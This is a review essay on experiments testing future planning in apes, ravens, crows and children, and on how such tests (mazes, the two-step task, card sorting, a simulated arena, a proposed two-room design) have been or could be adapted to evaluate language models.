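Tool use avoids the problem of instinct that food storing raises, at least in species that have no instinct for the tool in question. *What can associative learning do for planning?* (Lind, 2018) reconstructs step by step a 2006 study in which Mulcahy and Call tested orangutans and bonobos. Each ape first practised inserting a tube into an apparatus to get a reward, in at least eleven trials. Then the experimenters blocked access to the apparatus and let the ape choose between the tube and three useless objects. They moved the ape to a waiting room and cleared away any objects it had left behind. An hour later the ape could return to the apparatus with its chosen object.

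The apes had 16 such trials, then 12 more with a delay of 14 hours. A third experiment used a hook for reaching a bottle as the tool and had another 16 trials, with a delay of one hour. The apes took the right object more often than the quarter of the time expected by chance.

Mulcahy and Call suspected that the apes might have learned only that carrying the tool led to a reward. To check, they tested apes that were new to the study and rewarded them for bringing back the hook, without requiring them to use it. If the reward alone had taught the earlier apes to carry the tool, the new apes should have learned to carry it too. They brought it back only 2 times out of 16, and Mulcahy and Call concluded that the earlier apes had shown "a genuine case of future planning".

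Lind doubts that the comparison is evidence of foresight. In the hook experiment, using the hook produced the reward directly, which would make both the hook and its use valuable to the ape. In the control, more time passed between picking up the hook and getting the reward, and using the hook did not produce the reward. Learning by association is weaker under these conditions, so an ape without foresight should also do worse in the control.

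The apes got a reward whenever they chose correctly and then used the tool, so the test itself could have trained them to choose it over the 16 trials. The devaluation experiments with rats avoided this problem by withholding the reward during the test.

### The dispute over ravens

Ravens store food, but they don't usually use tools, and nobody has seen them barter in the wild. In *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, Kabadayi and Osvath (2017) used both activities to test whether ravens can plan for things other than storing food. They worked with five hand-raised adult birds, four in each condition.

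In the tool condition, a raven learned in a few trials that dropping a certain stone into a box released food, and could also find out that other objects didn't work. The next day it saw the box with food inside but had no stone, and the experimenters took the box away. An hour later, in another place, they offered the raven a tray with the stone and three useless objects. They brought the box back fifteen minutes after the raven chose. The bartering condition followed the same procedure, except that the raven had practised trading a token to a person for food 35 times, and a different person offered the tray in the test.

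Other experiments lengthened the delay to 17 hours or added to the tray a small piece of food that the raven could eat at once. When the tray held neither the stone nor the token, every raven took this food every time.

| Experiment, in the order the ravens did them | Immediate food on the tray | Stone chosen | Token chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15-minute delay | No | 50 of 56 | 143 of 144 |
| 15-minute delay | Yes | 31 of 42 | 41 of 56 |
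| 17-hour delay | No | 17 of 18 | 24 of 24 |
| Almost no delay | Yes | 42 of 42 | 56 of 56 |

Kabadayi and Osvath gave two main reasons for thinking that the ravens had planned. The first is that the ravens chose the useful object on all eight first attempts in the opening experiment, counting both conditions. By luck alone, this would happen about once in 65,000 times. The birds had not yet experienced the delay or the results of their choices, so Kabadayi and Osvath ruled out habit. The second reason is that the delay affected what the ravens chose. They preferred the stone or token to immediate food in about 73 per cent of trials when they had to wait and in every trial when they didn't. If the objects had merely become attractive in themselves, the delay should have made no difference.

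In National Geographic's *We Knew Ravens Are Smart. But Not This Smart* (2017), the psychologist Alex Taylor found it exciting that the ravens in the study had succeeded with behaviours they don't display in the wild, but said they might have been choosing whichever object they most associated with food. He developed this objection that year with Jonathan Redshaw and Thomas Suddendorf. During training, the stone and the token had led to food and the other objects hadn't. A raven could therefore choose correctly every time by picking the object it valued most at that moment, without considering what would happen in fifteen minutes. The birds also never had to attend to which problem lay ahead, because it was always the same one within each condition.

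This objection weakens the argument from first attempts. Success on a first attempt shows that the raven didn't learn the choice during the test, but it had already learned during training which object led to food.

Osvath and Kabadayi (2018), in *Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly*, stood by their conclusion. They defined flexible planning as making decisions about futures that one can't currently perceive, in domains where one has no predisposition. The ravens meet this definition, since the box and the bartering partner were absent when the ravens chose and neither task is natural to them. But the definition doesn't specify how the animal reaches its decision, which was what the critics questioned.

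Later that year, Lind asked whether association alone could produce the results. He simulated the raven and ape studies with a learner that stores two kinds of numbers. One is the value v of performing behaviour B on seeing stimulus S. The other is the value w of the stimulus itself. When B leads to a new stimulus S′, the learner updates both:

> change in v(S, B) = α × [u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S, B)]
>
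> change in w(S) = α × [u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S)]

Here u is an inborn value, high for food and zero for a bottle cap, and α is the learning rate. The w term lets a neutral object become rewarding because of what tends to follow it. Psychologists call this conditioned reinforcement, and animal trainers use it when they teach a rabbit to work for the sound of a clicker. Like the learner with cached values in the maze, Lind's learner can't simulate outcomes.

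A simplified calculation with Lind's settings shows how such a learner comes to save tokens. The learning rate is 0.2, the good food is worth 6, and every behaviour starts with a value of 1. After the first exchange, the sight of the person who takes tokens is worth a fifth of 6, or 1.2. From the second exchange on, some of that value passes back to taking the token. After 35 exchanges, taking the token is worth almost 6. Five unrewarded attempts with a useless object reduce the value of taking it from 1 to about 0.3. Under Lind's choice rule, behaviours with higher values are more likely, but the others still have some chance. Without the small penalty he assigns to each behaviour, a simulated raven offered the token and three useless objects takes the token about 99 times in 100. The real ravens took it 143 times out of 144.

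Lind ran 500 simulated subjects through each study with the same settings. The subjects chose correctly more often than chance from the start, did worse when the tray held immediate food and a delay followed, and did almost perfectly in the last raven experiment. They also reproduced the apes' lower scores, which Lind attributes to less practice and to the lack of any training with the useless objects. A version without the w term failed because a behaviour that doesn't lead straight to a reward could never gain value, and its simulated ravens increasingly took the immediate food. Lind's claim is therefore about a fairly capable form of association. It fits an old observation about self-control in sunfish and shore crabs, which also reject poor prey when better prey is plentiful.

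The simulation offers another explanation for the effect of the delay. In the last experiment, the ravens could use the object and get food straight after each choice, while in the earlier ones they had to wait until the delay was over. More frequent reward raises the stored values. By the last experiment, the ravens had also already made dozens of rewarded choices.

Lind's results don't show that the ravens learned in this way. The simulated birds chose the stone less often than the real ones, and their preference for the token fell less sharply when there was immediate food on the tray. Lind also had to guess some of the inputs, such as how much experience the ravens had with the useless objects. He concludes only that nobody can rule out association as a full explanation of these studies. This undermines the argument for planning, which depended on ruling out association.

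### Choosing between two useful objects

If the problem is that only one object on the tray is valuable, experimenters can offer several valuable objects and vary which one will be useful. Dickerson and colleagues did this in 2018 with children aged three to seven. The children learned to get stickers from two machines, one that took red tokens and one that took blue. The experimenters then removed one machine and told the children they would return to the other. After an unrelated vocabulary test in a second room, the children could choose a token for the remaining machine, a token for the removed machine or a token they had never seen.

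One of 11 three-year-olds chose correctly, as did 14 of 44 four-year-olds, 39 of 61 five-year-olds, 34 of 49 six-year-olds and 36 of 47 seven-year-olds. Children choosing at random among the three tokens would be right a third of the time, about as often as the four-year-olds were. A child who only remembered which tokens had ever produced stickers would ignore the unfamiliar one and be right half the time. The five-year-olds did somewhat better than that, at 64 per cent, and the older children did clearly better. The younger children could still remember which problem they had seen, so forgetting doesn't explain their failure. Some earlier successes at age four may therefore have come from the appeal of a single object.

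Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues applied a similar idea to birds in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (2020), and registered their design in advance. The team included researchers from both sides of the argument. Taylor and Suddendorf had criticised the raven study, and Nicola Clayton had worked on the scrub-jay experiments.

The researchers started with nine crows and taught them to use a stick to get food out of a tube, a stone to open a platform box, and a hook to operate a dispenser. Then the crows learned the sequence of a trial. A crow saw an apparatus with food in it for one minute and moved to the next compartment. Five minutes later it could choose one of five objects, and ten minutes after that it could return to the apparatus. In this training the apparatus was always the tube. The right choice was the stick when the tube held meat, but if the tube held only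 apple and the objects included a piece of meat, the right choice was to take the meat. Three crows had dropped out before this stage and two failed it, which left four.

In the test, the crows saw the platform box on some trials and the dispenser on others. The tray held the stick, the stone, the hook, a ball and a small piece of apple. A crow that chose the object it most associated with food would take the stick, which was now always wrong. Whether the stone was right changed from trial to trial. A crow choosing at random would be right on 2 trials out of 10 on average. One crow was right on 9, two were right on 7 and one was right on 3. The three successful crows beat chance even if they had learned to ignore the ball and the apple and were choosing among only three tools. There was no sign that their scores improved during the test.

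This result rules out the explanation that worked for the ravens, because no fixed ranking of the objects would produce these scores, but another explanation remains. The crows already knew from training that the stone goes with the platform and the hook with the dispenser. Only the delayed sequence in which they met those pairings was new. A crow could remember the last apparatus it saw and take the tool that goes with it, without working out that it would return there in ten minutes. Boeckle and colleagues think some kind of associative learning is unlikely, partly because of the five- and ten-minute gaps, but concede that they can't completely rule it out. However, a gap before the choice mainly tests memory of the apparatus, and learned pairings don't fade in ten minutes.

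They also propose removing or destroying the apparatus in front of the crow before it chooses, as a control. A crow that only matches tools to apparatuses would still take the stone, while one preparing for the apparatus to return would take the apple. The children's experiment already includes a similar control, since one of the two machines was gone and its token was useless. Biologists took up the argument in 2021, when de Mahy, Esteve and Santariello published a critique, *New test, old problems*, and Boeckle and colleagues replied in *New Caledonian crows' planning behaviour*.

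The sample is also small. Boeckle and colleagues acknowledge this, and the one crow that failed the test was a quarter of it.

### Preparing for two possible outcomes

People often prepare for several futures at once, for example by packing both sunglasses and an umbrella. None of the tasks so far requires this, since each has one future problem with one solution. Redshaw and Suddendorf tested this ability in 2016 with a forked tube that has one opening at the top and two exits at the bottom. The experimenter drops food in, and the subject can't predict which exit it will come out of. Any food the subject doesn't catch falls out of reach. The only way to be sure of catching the food is to cover both exits, one with each hand.

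The great apes in the experiment failed, as do children up to the age of three. Children begin to succeed at four. The philosopher Christoph Hoerl and the psychologist Teresa McCormack interpret the apes' failure as a basic inability to represent two events as alternatives for the same future moment.

Other researchers suspect a problem of coordination, because the subject has to do the same thing with both hands at once. Partial success may also make the habit of covering one exit hard to give up, since an ape that does this still gets the food about half the time if the two exits are equally likely. Covering both exits on the first drop would be much better evidence of foresight than starting to do so after losing food many times, because by then the subject may have learned that this position works.

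In 2021 Engelmann and colleagues changed the design and concluded that chimpanzees do consider alternative possibilities. Corda and Zapata reply that the food in that experiment was already in a definite place and the chimpanzees just did not know where, so the alternatives concerned the present, not the future. Another objection is that the chimpanzees might have believed there was food in both places, and so might not have treated the possibilities as alternatives. Engelmann, Völter and colleagues (2024) respond by citing an earlier experiment in which chimpanzees stopped searching once they had found a reward in the first box. If they had thought that both boxes held food, they would have had reason to keep searching.

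### Does choosing an object require the future at all?

Hoerl and McCormack object more generally to object-choice tasks, based on a distinction between two ways of dealing with time. A creature with a temporal updating system keeps a model of the present world and overwrites it when new information comes in. It can learn sequences, follow seasons and find distant things desirable, but it never represents anything as past or future. A creature with a temporal reasoning system can represent other times, put them in order and understand that its present actions affect later events but not earlier ones.

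An animal could pass the spoon test by updating alone. A crow's model of the present could include a platform box next door and the fact that stones open such boxes. That would make a stone worth having, and the crow could pick it up without thinking about ten minutes from now. This crow wouldn't merely be responding to a stored value, so the objection would hold even if experimenters ruled out association.

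Hoerl and McCormack therefore look for tasks where the subject must put future events in order. In a 2018 study by Martin-Ordas, children aged three to five saw a locked box of marbles in one room and a marble run in another. They could then take one of three objects with them, and the right one was the key to the box. Children under five chose the key but didn't know which room to visit first, while most five-year-olds did. In an earlier task by McColgan and McCormack, children had to leave a camera in one of several lockers so that they could later photograph a zoo's kangaroo. They didn't reliably choose a locker they would pass before reaching the kangaroo until they were five.

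Corda and Zapata accept both lines of criticism and build a definition from them. An animal has future-oriented cognition in their restricted sense if its behaviour is too flexible for association alone to explain and it represents future states as well as the present. They do not require the animal to imagine itself in the future, because nobody can check that without language. They argue that New Caledonian crows meet both conditions.

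Corda and Zapata rely on the study by Boeckle and colleagues for the first condition and on *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems* (Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues, 2019) for the second. The 2019 study gave crows a tool that couldn't reach the food but could get them another tool that would. A crow might use a stick to get a stone from a tube, then use the stone to release food from a platform. Each stage was out of sight of the others, and the crow had to avoid a distractor that didn't help it get the food. The crows could explore the apparatuses beforehand but had to arrange the steps themselves. Since a creature with only an updating system reproduces events in the order it learned them, Corda and Zapata argue that these crows must have represented the order of future steps, though perhaps only over short periods.

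Corda and Zapata's argument is stronger on the second condition than on the first. A crow that had memorised one sequence would fail when the arrangement changed. A crow might still choose one step at a time, using a stick on a tube and, once it has a stone, using that on a platform. The distractors make this less likely, because a crow that used its tool on the nearest suitable apparatus would sometimes end up with nothing. On the first condition, Corda and Zapata treat the crows' choice of the stone or the hook over the familiar stick as evidence against association, but the crows would make the same choices if they matched each tool to the last apparatus they saw.

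They also limit their conclusion to some adult crows. In the study by Boeckle and colleagues, two of the three crows that passed were less than a year old, so only one adult bird supports that conclusion, and it got 7 of 10 trials right. Corda and Zapata find it notable that crows succeed where four-year-olds fail, but the crows had 20 to 25 training trials on the sequence before their test, so this comparison also needs care.

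## Which of these tests can be given to language models

Most of the animal tests are easy to turn into prompts, because a language model can read about a maze or a locked box and reply with a choice. It is harder to keep them as tests of foresight. The delay, the second room and the sated animal each ruled out a simpler explanation, but some of these features don't rule out anything when the subject is a model.

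Researchers ran most of the versions described below on models released between 2020 and early 2025. Developers have since replaced those models, so the scores are a poor guide to current ones. The designs still matter, because a test's weaknesses remain when someone repeats it on a newer model.

### What changes in translation

The satiety tests with jays made a present desire conflict with a later one, but a model has no appetite. A prompt can state "you are full", but the model is then continuing a story about a full character, and its training data contain many such stories. Better substitutes are limits that really affect what the model can do, such as a fixed number of tool calls or room to save only one file.

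A delay of 17 hours is no harder for a language model than a delay of one second, because the model computes nothing between requests. Experimenters can instead give the model unrelated work between the problem and the choice, which at least moves the problem further back in the context window.

The problem is still in the model's context window, though, so the model can draw on the full description when it chooses, whereas a crow in the next compartment can't see the apparatus when it picks a tool. Starting a fresh context before the choice would remove too much, since the model would have no information about the problem beyond any notes the harness passes on. A fresh context is more useful after the choice, when it prevents the model from going back and choosing again.

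A prompt that asks a model which item to take for tomorrow reveals that tomorrow matters, so the model only has to solve a stated problem. Scrub-jays get no such hint in the experiment about breakfast. To test whether a model prepares without one, experimenters have to let the choice come up in the middle of other work.

Published psychology experiments may also be in a model's training data. Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3 twelve short scenarios, many of them from famous studies. It answered six correctly and made plausibly human mistakes on the rest. In one scenario, it had to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. GPT-3 correctly chose A and 7 when the cards were listed in the usual order (A, K, 4, 7), but chose A and K when they were listed as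 4, 7, A, K. The order doesn't affect the correct answer, so GPT-3 was probably relying on its familiarity with the usual version.

In other ways, models are easier to test than animals. An experimenter can start every trial from the same state, so nothing learned on one trial carries over to the next. The same model can also do the task with and without a piece of information, which gives a better-matched control group than any animal study could have. But thirty runs of one prompt cannot be counted as thirty subjects, because they show only how consistently the model answers that prompt. Testing whether its success generalises requires new prompts. De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers have no agreed procedure for any of this.

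### Mazes described in words

CogEval, a protocol for measuring cognitive abilities in language models, is the most direct adaptation of the revaluation tests. Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and planning in Large Language Models with CogEval*, based its first tests on experiments with people, including the one in which rewards or pictures changed places. They tested eight models, including GPT-4, on 15 kinds of task in six differently shaped networks of connected places, people or objects. They ran each prompt 30 times on OpenAI's three models and once on the others, at three temperature settings, which control how randomly the software picks each token.

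The simplest prompt describes six rooms. From the lobby, the model can choose room 1 or room 2. Room 1 leads through room 3 to room 5, where a chest holds 10 dollars. Room 2 leads through room 4 to room 6, where a chest holds 50 dollars, so room 2 is the better choice. A second prompt then describes a change, and the model chooses again. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and are averages over different room layouts, including this one.

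| Change | Example in the six rooms | Best choice | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Claude 1 | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward revaluation | The chest in room 5 now holds 100 dollars | Room 1 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Transition revaluation | Room 3 now leads to room 6, and room 4 to room 5 | Room 1 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Shortcut | A new room 7 leads straight to room 6 | Room 7 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.11 |
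| Detour | The usual way to the 50 dollars closes, but a new one runs through rooms 7 and 8 | Room 7 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.19 |

Even the successes are hard to interpret. In both revaluation examples, the best choice changes from room 2 to room 1, so a model that switched whenever it read about a change would get both right. Guessing would also succeed half the time, because there are only two rooms. In the shortcut example, the old route through room 2 still leads to the same 50 dollars, so a model that ignored the new door would earn as much as one that used it.

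The table also doesn't show which kind of learner the models resemble. GPT-4, like people, did slightly better with changed rewards than with changed connections, but GPT-3.5 did slightly worse with changed rewards, and scores varied widely within each condition. The models had read the whole maze moments earlier, so they had no map built up over long experience that could be out of date.

The failures on larger networks are more informative. Models could often list which places were directly connected, but they still proposed routes that used connections that didn't exist, were needlessly long or returned to places already visited. In one network of tightly connected clusters, GPT-4 had to find the shortest path to a place one cluster away. It failed all 30 times at the least random setting and succeeded at most 10 per cent of the time at more random settings. Size alone doesn't explain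 these failures, because performance was worse on a branching network of 7 places than on one of 12 places in parallel lines.

Momennejad and colleagues suggest that the models did better on small mazes because those prompts include every full route. After a change, the model has to alter only one step of a route already given in the prompt. In the clustered networks, the prompt gives only single connections, so the model has to build the route itself. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that the models had no general planning ability without extra help. That conclusion was reasonable for 2023, although failing a revaluation test doesn't prove that a system can't plan. In earlier work they cite, Dreamer v2, MuZero and PlaNet also failed when rewards changed, even though these game-playing or control systems do plan with a learned model of their environment.

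Asking GPT-4 for intermediate steps raised its score from 0.56 to 1.00 on the ordinary shortcut task but left it at about 0.5 on a version with a teleportation portal. Telling it to search the network one layer of connections at a time didn't reliably help it find longer paths.

The team thought contamination was unlikely for two reasons. The human experiments used pictures or videos, so nobody had published these prompts, and GPT-4 could not explain the experiments or draw their mazes when given a reference to a figure in the original papers. The second check is weak because a model may have learned how such puzzles usually work without being able to recall a figure from a particular paper.

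Later models can do at least part of what CogEval required. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) tested 11 models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 families, whose weights are public. Each prompt stated two relationships, such as "Alice has daughter Beth" and "Beth has daughter Carol", and asked about a third that followed from them. The 14 problem types also included age comparisons and networks of biological interactions. Models with more than about ten billion weights usually answered correctly, without examples or special training, and did as well when random three-letter strings replaced the names.

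Qin and colleagues altered the models' internal activations and found that the models mostly stored the two links separately and combined them when a question required it. This is closer to a transition model than to a successor representation. It suggests that these models would handle a changed link well, since they have no precomputed route to correct. But the problems involve no rewards or actions, and a chain of two links is far shorter than the routes on which GPT-4 failed. The problems also use invented names but rely on the familiar rule that a daughter's daughter is a granddaughter, so only the individuals are new.

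### The two-step task

The two-step task runs over many rounds and tests the same contrast between cached values and model-based search. It needs little adaptation for language models because people already do it on a screen. In the version that Binz and Schulz used, the player takes a spaceship to planet X or planet Y. The ship reaches the chosen planet 70 per cent of the time and the other planet 30 per cent. The player then trades with one of two aliens there and receives either treasure or junk. Each alien's chance of giving treasure drifts slowly, so the player has to keep learning.

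The two kinds of learner choose differently after a ship bound for X lands on Y by accident and the player finds treasure. A learner with cached values credits the choice that preceded the reward and picks the ship to X again. A model-based learner credits planet Y and switches ships. Suppose it now expects treasure 60 per cent of the time on Y and 40 per cent on X. Since each ship reaches its intended planet 70 per cent of the time, the ship to Y has a 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54 chance of treasure, and the ship to X has a 0.46 chance. If the accidental landing yields junk instead, the learner with cached values switches ships and the model-based learner picks the ship to X again.

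Binz and Schulz ran 200 games of 20 rounds with GPT-3. When an accidental landing led to treasure, GPT-3 became less likely to choose the same ship again, and when it led to junk, more likely. Binz and Schulz took this as a sign of model-based learning. The result was surprising because GPT-3 had just given the intuitive but wrong answer to all three questions on a well-known test of reflection. In another experiment, on cause and effect, GPT-3 made the same predictions under two different causal structures, as if it had ignored the structure.

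*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to 35 models as part of a set of seven psychology experiments. The commercial models that could do the task were at least as model-based as people, and GPT-4 was clearly more so. Across all 35 models, larger ones were more model-based, while the amount of training data and training on code made no clear difference.

Estimates of how a model's size affects its results depend partly on guesses, because some companies don't disclose the size. Coda-Forno and colleagues list Claude 1 at 100 billion weights and GPT-4 at 1,760 billion, while CogEval lists Claude 1 at 52 billion and GPT-4's size as unknown.

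They also tried two prompts on five of the models. Telling a model to break the problem into steps raised its model-based score by about 65 per cent. Telling it to identify the key concepts and principles first, and then reason from them, raised the score by about 119 per cent. The weights were the same under each prompt, so "model-based" describes a model under a particular prompt rather than the model in general. The prompts may also have worked partly by indicating that the problem had a structure worth looking for.

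A player could pass this test by following a much simpler fixed rule: choose the same ship after treasure on a normal landing or junk on an accidental one, and otherwise switch. The player would look model-based in the usual analysis without ever estimating what either planet was worth. *Learning to reinforcement learn (2016)* illustrates a related problem with a neural network that was trained by a model-free algorithm, yet whose choices in a modified two-step task had the pattern that neuroscientists conventionally attribute to model-based control. Training may have given the network a shortcut or a procedure that uses the structure of the task, and either would produce the same pattern of choices.

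Experimenters could change the game midway to distinguish a model-based learner from a player who follows the fixed rule. If they state in the prompt that accidental landings now happen 70 per cent of the time, a model-based learner should choose the ship bound for X to reach Y. A player who follows the fixed rule will make systematic mistakes, because it still treats a landing on the other planet as rare.

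Software generates new rewards for every game, so no model can have memorised the right sequence of choices, though it can still have learned the strategy. Psych-101, a dataset of people's choices in psychology experiments, includes human two-step data. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models (2026)* used two sets from Psych-101, with 91,500 trials from 306 people in all. A newer model that plays well may have been trained on text that includes both the task and good strategies for it.

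### Noticing change from feedback alone

In CogEval, models are told about changes to the task, so they can react to the announcement. Several tests in *Reflection-Bench* change the task without warning. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave this benchmark to 16 models, including early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1.

In a card-sorting test, language models had to match cards by shape, colour or number, and were told only whether each match was right. The rule changed every 12 trials. Average accuracy was 80 per cent under the first rule, shape, then fell to 44 per cent for colour and 26 per cent for number, and rose to 76 per cent when shape returned. Most models kept sorting by shape after the rule changed, as a rat with a habit keeps pressing a lever.

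The models might have favoured shape because of their training, or they might have kept using whichever rule came first. Every run began with shape, so the results can't distinguish between these explanations. Starting some runs with number would make it possible to tell them apart.

Another task, the meta-bandit, comes closer to testing anticipation. The model repeatedly chooses between two options, only one of which is rewarded, and the rewarded option changes every two trials. After a few rounds, a model could learn to switch in time for each change and win every trial. None of the 16 models picked up the pattern in 20 rounds (40 trials). Most stayed with an option after a win and switched after a loss, which wins only about 20 of the 40 trials because each change comes right after a win.

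The failure is surprising because the task doesn't require planning. A model could have passed by continuing a left, left, right, right pattern, which should be easy for a system trained to continue sequences. A pass by a newer model would therefore be fairly weak evidence of foresight.

Another test checked whether language models can learn a transition model from experience. They had to predict tomorrow's weather from today's weather and a sensor reading. One reading meant that the weather would stay the same nine times out of ten, and the other meant that it would change nine times out of ten. Li and colleagues tried 44 combinations of model and prompting method. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when told to reason step by step, learned both patterns in both sessions, and four other combinations learned them in one session. Many models used only the weather or only the sensor. A model that can't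 learn from experience what leads to what will choose badly in a two-step task, even if it plans well with information it has read.

To check for contamination, Li and colleagues compared a Llama model with Centaur, a version of it trained further on data from human psychology experiments. Centaur did no better, so they concluded that leaked test data were not a serious problem. But the comparison shows only that the extra training didn't help. The original Llama model's training data might already have included descriptions of these classic tests, and the human data used to train Centaur include people's mistakes.

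### A body in a simulated arena

All these tests describe the problem in words, which solves part of it for the model. The Animal-AI environment avoids this by placing the subject in a simulated three-dimensional arena with walls, ramps, tunnels and movable blocks. Its designers based the tasks on laboratory studies of animals and first used them in a 2019 competition for AI systems. The subject earns points by finding green and yellow spheres and has to avoid red ones. It also loses points as time passes, which substitutes for the hunger that motivates animals.

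In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) connected Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro to the arena. At each step, a model received a picture and its remaining health. It replied with written thoughts about what to do next and commands to move a certain distance or turn by a certain angle. The models attempted each of 40 tasks three times. The tasks ranged from walking up to a visible sphere to remembering one that had gone out of sight and using objects as tools. Fifty-nine children aged 6 to 10, who had already done the same tasks, did better than the models.

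We can learn little about planning from this comparison alone. A model could work out the right route and still fail because it misjudged a distance in the picture. Momentum also carries the simulated body slightly further than the command specifies, and the model sees no new picture until it has finished a series of commands, so it can't correct its course right away as a child can. To find out whether planning is the weak point, experimenters could give the model an exact written map of the arena, or give it the right plan and test whether it can carry that plan out.

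The arena avoids one problem with text, because nobody has to tell the model that a ramp is useful or that a sphere behind a wall still exists. But Mecattaf and colleagues instructed the models to write down their position and plan their actions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models would have planned without being asked.

### Which tests carry over

The table covers seven tests. Its last column separates versions that researchers have run from proposals.

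| Test | What it needs | What could play that part in a model | Does it transfer? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revaluation | A learned task, then a changed reward or connection before the next choice | A maze in the prompt, followed by news of the change | With changes, since description replaces experience | Run in CogEval |
| Detour | A familiar route that closes while another stays open | A blocked door or an unavailable software tool | With changes, for the same reason | Run in CogEval, with doors |
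| Two-step | Many rounds with common and rare results | The same game in text, with each result added to the context | As it is | Run by Binz and Schulz and in CogBench |
| Two-room | A problem in one place, a choice of items in another, and no present use for the right one | Two contexts, with only the chosen item passing between them | With changes | Proposal |
| Food storing for a future need | A present desire that conflicts with a later one | Room for one file, a current job that uses one file and a later job that needs another | Not with satiety, but with changes as a storage task | Proposal |
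| Forked tube | One event with two possible outcomes, and an action that covers both | A later random choice between two file formats, with room to save both | With changes | Proposal |
| Delayed gratification | A tempting reward within reach during a wait | Nothing for the wait itself; amounts and dates for a stated preference | Not at all as waiting; as it is for stated preferences | Stated preferences run in CogBench |

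Tests of delayed gratification lose the most when adapted for language models. An animal or a child has to hold back while the smaller reward is in reach, but a model doesn't experience the wait or receive the reward. Coda-Forno and colleagues gave models a series of choices between smaller sums soon and larger sums later, as psychologists do with adults. LLaMA-2-70 tended to take the earlier sum, while LLaMA-2-70-chat, the same model after further training for conversation, chose the later sum much more often. GPT-4 chose roughly as people do. The difference between the LLaMA models suggests that conversational training can change a model's stated preference for later rewards, but it doesn't show that either model would give up an immediate gain during a real task.

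The storage proposal tries to recreate the jay's conflict between present and future needs in an agent that has no appetite. The agent can keep one file between sessions. Its current job uses a map constantly and a price list hardly at all, but in earlier rounds the next session always supplied a map and no prices. An agent that keeps whatever is useful now will save the map, and one that prepares for the next session will save the price list. However, an agent could also succeed by following a simple rule of saving whatever was missing last time, as could the jays that stored food where they had gone without breakfast. To rule this out, testers could tell the agent that the next session will, for the first time, supply prices but no map.

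Describing the forked tube to a model would make the test too easy, since any model that knows the published experiment could answer that it should put a hand under each exit. In the disguised version in the table, an agent might save both formats out of routine, because careful programmers often save files in several formats. The experimenters could impose a small penalty for each saved copy and sometimes reveal in advance which format the later program will need. An agent that weighs the possible outcomes should save only that format when it is revealed. This wouldn't settle whether the agent is considering possible futures or an unknown present, which is also disputed for chimpanzees. Saving both copies is right whether the program will pick a format tomorrow or picked one yesterday without the agent knowing.

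### An illustrated two-room test

The following design is an illustration, and no one is known to have run it. It adapts Suddendorf and Busby's two-room test and applies the main lesson of the raven dispute, that no item should be valuable in itself.

The experimenters invent 20 devices. One, the "brelling", has two arms and opens only when they balance. The left arm holds three weights and the right holds one, and a weight drops off the left arm every night. An agent reads this among many other entries while cataloguing a workshop, and is scheduled to return the next morning. At the end of the job, it may take one of four discs from a storeroom. The discs weigh as much as one, two, three and four of the weights.

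The right choice is the disc that weighs one. By morning, the left arm will hold two weights and the right arm one, so one more will balance them. An agent that picks a disc to suit the brelling as it is today will take the disc that weighs two and fail. The New Caledonian crows could succeed by matching a tool to the last apparatus they had seen, but that strategy doesn't work here. The other 19 devices have different mechanisms and overnight changes. Across the set, the right item is the smallest as often as it is the largest or any size in between, and its position in the list varies.

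The experimenters then close the context and open a new one containing only the device in its morning state and the chosen item. The agent can try the item but can't fetch another, so its choice is final, and the result doesn't depend on how well it explains itself. Each device gets one trial in a separate run, so the agent can't learn from earlier results.

An agent that picks at random among four items will be right on 5 of the 20 devices on average. The probability of getting at least 12 right by luck is

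> P(12 or more) = the sum, for k from 12 to 20, of C(20, k) × 0.25^k × 0.75^(20 − k) ≈ 0.0009

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k devices the agent gets right. A score of 12 or more would therefore happen by luck about once in a thousand tests.

That calculation assumes that all four items look equally plausible. If two discs were obviously absurd, an agent that guessed between the other two would get 10 right on average and would reach 12 about a quarter of the time. The agent would need 17 correct choices to make luck as unlikely an explanation as before. The children's experiment with red and blue tokens had the same complication.

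A control group shows whether the model can choose the right items without the catalogue entries. The same model does the same job with the same 20 sets of items, but the entry for each device is missing. Suppose the main group gets 12 right. If the control group gets 11 or 12 right, the model is following some preference among the items, and the main result means nothing. If the control group gets 5 right, the entries probably made the difference, but luck could also produce that gap. If the entries had no effect, a gap at least that large in the expected direction would still appear about 3 times in 100, given 17 correct choices overall. Testing more devices would make the comparison more reliable.

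A second control is based on one that Boeckle and colleagues proposed for crows. The agent reads in the catalogue that the workshop will scrap the device that evening, and one of the other items has some small use elsewhere. If the agent still picks the disc that fits the device, it is solving a puzzle about the device rather than preparing for the morning.

If a model passed with both controls in place, neither a fixed ranking of the items nor matching each item to the device as last shown could explain the result. The model would have had to use the information it was given about the change. That would be good evidence of flexible anticipation but weaker evidence of episodic anticipation, because the model could choose the disc by general reasoning about balances, without representing the particular morning when the agent returns.

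The model might also have learned the whole procedure in training. School textbooks are full of problems in which a quantity changes overnight and the reader has to work out what will be needed. A model that recognised the storeroom as the end of such a problem would compute the answer in the same way as one preparing for its own next job. Offering the agent one item from four also strongly hints that there is something to solve. Experimenters could weaken the hint by leaving the discs on a shelf among hundreds of other objects and never mentioning that the agent may take one. The one-in-four chance of guessing correctly would then no longer apply, so experimenters would have to use the control group to measure how often the agent takes the right disc by chance.

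## Planning benchmarks that disguise or alter familiar problems

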